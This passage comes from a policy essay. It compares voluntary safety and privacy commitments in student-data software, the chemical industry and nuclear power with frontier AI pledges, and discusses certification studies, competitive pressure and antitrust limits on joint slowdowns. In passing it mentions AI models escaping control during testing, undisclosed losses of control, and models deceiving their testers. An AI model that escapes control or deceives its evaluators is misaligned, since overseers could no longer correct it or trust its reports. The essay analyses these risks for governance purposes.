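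On the other hand, a sponsor with few signatories loses more by removing one. FPF could drop Illuminate and still have hundreds of signatories. If the governments behind the Seoul commitments removed Google or OpenAI, they would lose the promises of a leading developer.

The customers differ too. A school district buys software for the children whose data is at risk, and their parents can complain to the school board. The district therefore has some reason to drop a vendor that breaks its promises, as New York City did with Illuminate. A business that buys an AI model to write code has much less reason, because a model that escaped during testing would mostly harm other people. The threat of lost sales is therefore likely to deter AI developers less than school software vendors, relative to the harm each could cause.

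This contrast is easy to exaggerate. PowerSchool still served 90 of the 100 largest districts after its breach, so customers' concern for the victims is not enough if switching is hard. Some AI customers also bear part of the risk, such as a law firm that sends confidential files to a developer. Governments buy AI models and are responsible for public safety, so they could write safety promises into their purchasing contracts, much as districts did with privacy promises.

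### Failures that stay hidden or can't be undone

Data breaches tend to come to light because the attackers want money or the company has to notify schools, but AI failures may stay hidden. California says OpenAI had not disclosed most of its losses of control. A school vendor could also hide a broken promise, for example by secretly keeping old records. But an AI model may itself deceive the people testing it, which a student database can't do.

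Late enforcement is also less useful for AI than for student data. The states settled with Illuminate almost four years after its breach, and the settlements still protected the data it held. If an AI model helped someone start an epidemic, a settlement four years later would do little good, and the damage could be more than the company could pay for. So checks before a model is used matter more than they did for school software.

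Data security also has well-established methods. By 2021 any competent security engineer knew to encrypt sensitive records and cancel former employees' access, so the FTC could call Illuminate's failures unreasonable without inventing a standard. AI developers don't agree on how to show that a model is safe. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and OpenAI has no definitive test for long-range autonomy. If an AI company promised "reasonable" safety measures, a regulator would have little to compare them with.

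But much of a developer's safety work is ordinary security, such as protecting model weights, limiting staff access and monitoring test environments. The lessons from student data apply to this work almost unchanged, and California's suit against OpenAI is largely about this kind of security.

### What a promise costs when rivals don't make it

A school vendor that gave up advertising might lose some sales to a free rival, but privacy could also win it customers. AI developers have less to gain from slowing down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several leading labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

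An example with invented figures shows how much the cost depends on what rivals do. Two labs have each finished a new model and must decide whether to release it now or spend six months on safety work first. The table shows what each would earn.

| | Lab B releases | Lab B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A releases** | A: $10 billion, B: $10 billion | A: $13 billion, B: $6 billion |
| **Lab A holds back** | A: $6 billion, B: $13 billion | A: $9.5 billion, B: $9.5 billion |

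If Lab A holds back its model alone, it gives up $4 billion. If both labs hold back, each gives up only $0.5 billion, so both might sign a joint promise that neither would make alone. But once they have signed, either lab can gain $3.5 billion by releasing its model while the other waits. A joint promise therefore costs each lab much less than a lone one, but someone needs to enforce it because the temptation to break it is almost as strong.

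AI companies can still make some sacrifices unilaterally despite competition. OpenAI slowed training on its own in August 2026 while it worked out new safeguards. But a delay of weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the years-long pause that Karnofsky thought Anthropic's old policy might have required.

### The chemical industry's programme

The US chemical industry started a voluntary safety programme, Responsible Care, in 1989. The industry's reputation had collapsed after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Its trade association required every member to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. Companies set their own targets, assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive.

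*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had become cleaner. This was possible because federal law required large plants to report their toxic emissions every year, whether or not they belonged to the programme. No comparable record exists for student data or AI safety.

Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a fairly harmless alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size and line of business.

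King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme helped. Firms that were dirtier than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, and in the main analysis members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between plants or firms. However, that test has limited power because it depends on firms that joined or left after 1990, and membership grew only from 130 to 160.

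Weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. An association that reported only its members' progress could therefore have claimed a large success for a programme that had no effect.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) reached a harsher conclusion. It studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and adjusted statistically for companies choosing whether to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of reductions.

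The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found that membership reduced accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%, but a second method gave a reduction of only 0.66, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The contrast with pollution may arise because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from slow emissions. If so, AI companies may have good reason to prevent failures that damage their own systems and less reason to prevent those that mostly harm other people.

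The programme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one firm's accident did less harm to other chemical firms after the programme began. Careless members share that benefit, which may help explain why dirtier firms joined.

### What outside certification changed

*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that by 2002 regulations covered 75% of Responsible Care's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. The trade association responded by requiring outside certification. From 2005, independent auditors visited members' headquarters and plants, and each company had to renew its certificate every three years.

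Researchers couldn't detect a benefit from third-party certification, which looks like the remedy the student data pledge lacked. The published version of the study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in members' emissions after certification began with the change at other plants over the same years, and found no statistically discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

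The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals. They did not require emissions to fall below any set level, so a company with a well-run system and modest goals could pass. This can't be the full explanation, because Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies in which plants certified under ISO 14001, an international standard that also covers management systems, cut emissions more than other plants. The accident studies also leave open the possibility that certification added little because the programme had already reduced accidents.

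In both the chemical and student data programmes, companies made broad promises and largely reported on themselves, and the sponsor rarely expelled anyone. FPF removed two companies in a decade, and King and Lenox reported that the chemical association had removed none for breaking the codes. In both, membership was a poor guide to how companies behaved, although some groups of Pledge apps did better than average.

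The student data and chemical industry evidence differ on certification. Internet Safety Labs' tests of school apps suggested that certification worked better than a pledge, but they covered only one point in time. The chemical studies are better evidence of certification's effects because they followed the same plants before and after the rule changed. They give AI evaluators a reason to test the model and its safeguards as well as the company's procedures.

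King and Lenox also discuss an industry programme that seems to have worked. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects American nuclear plants on behalf of the companies that run them. Twice it gave its assessment of a plant to the government's nuclear regulator, which could then inspect the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown. Like frontier AI, the nuclear industry has few companies and a risk of catastrophe. But nuclear companies barely competed with one another, whereas AI developers compete intensely. A powerful regulator also backed the institute, while California's SB 53 gives the state no inspectors.

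### When companies follow through

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined why some companies keep voluntary commitments and others don't. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had a poor compliance record or had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions.

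The first finding fits the student data record well, because almost nobody inspected school vendors and several of the problems outsiders found were basic. Illuminate also fits the finding about poor records, because an outside firm had warned it twice about the same weakness before the breach.

The finding about threats can be reconciled with the idea that companies keep promises when breaking them would harm them, because a threat made before a company signs is different from surveillance afterwards. A company that signs to escape punishment has already got what it wanted. Obama's threat to name the companies outside the Pledge, for example, stopped mattering to a company once it had signed. Companies that volunteer probably intended to change anyway.

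Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement. The facilities they studied already had to obey the Clean Air Act, a detailed law that inspectors enforced. AI companies are making promises before most such rules exist, so a voluntary programme that worked under that law might fail for AI.

### Antitrust law and joint promises

If making a promise alone puts an AI company at too great a disadvantage, it has an obvious reason to make one jointly with its competitors. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide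 class of subscribers.

Huamani reports that the plaintiffs call this an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They object to rivals agreeing among themselves to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. The four companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

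American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that the companies agreed to do something, and four executives publicly praising the same idea may not be enough. Private contacts could help the plaintiffs' case. Two days before the lawsuit, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI's policy chief said the three companies had been in contact for several weeks. But companies can discuss safety without agreeing to delay a product.

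The companies disagree about whether they need legal protection. Amodei wrote that the government should at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The administration used "moat-digging" to mean that the companies want to keep competitors out.

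FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the companies' sincerity because they were asking for both more regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible, since a lab that fears slowing down alone would benefit from either a law or an agreement that also binds its rivals. Ferguson still has reason to be wary, because companies could use a broad exemption to delay products for commercial reasons while claiming to do so for safety.

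Among supporters of more legal protection, Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from joint safety testing and information sharing, even when these are clearly beneficial. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) reports that the Biden administration withdrew the 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors as it left office, leaving a gap in guidance, and that the two agencies asked in February 2026 what should replace them. CEI, a free-market think tank, asked them for safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity, meaning defined kinds of cooperation that regulators would not challenge.

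ICLE, a law and economics research centre, gives the example of OpenAI and Anthropic, which evaluated each other's models in 2025 but included only those already public. It cites a suggestion in Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, that antitrust concerns may keep companies from including unreleased models. That is plausible, but a company also has a commercial reason not to show a rival its next product.

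Other experts think companies can already do a good deal together on safety. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose ways to structure safety talks without one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked contributors whether the law should treat an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection.

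People disagree less about an exemption for some promises than for others. If labs share a method for testing whether a model can help make a weapon, each can still release what it likes. If they agree that nobody will release a stronger model before June, they directly limit what customers can buy. The second promise does more to solve the problem of slowing down alone, but it is much harder to defend under antitrust law, and enforcing it would be harder still. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit how far an industry can penalise members for breaking a collective agreement, which is partly why the chemical association had so little control over its members.

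The Pledge apparently met no antitrust challenge, although one of its sponsors was a trade association. Each signatory made its own promise about how it would treat pupils' data, and none agreed to charge more, release fewer products or slow their development. Schools, as the customers, generally wanted these limits. The main penalty was removal from a list, after which a company could sell to schools as before. Keeping the promise was also little burden for a vendor, so it didn't need to know that its rivals had signed.

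AI companies can copy that form for promises that each can keep even if its rivals do not, such as giving evaluators access or publishing test results. The Seoul undertaking to hold back a dangerous model also has that form, since each company applies its own thresholds, but if one company holds back a model, its rivals may still release theirs. A law that bound every developer would prevent this without any agreement between competitors, and the plaintiffs accept that companies may ask for one. The federal government may not pass one soon. President Trump has rejected the companies' calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an antitrust exemption for them.
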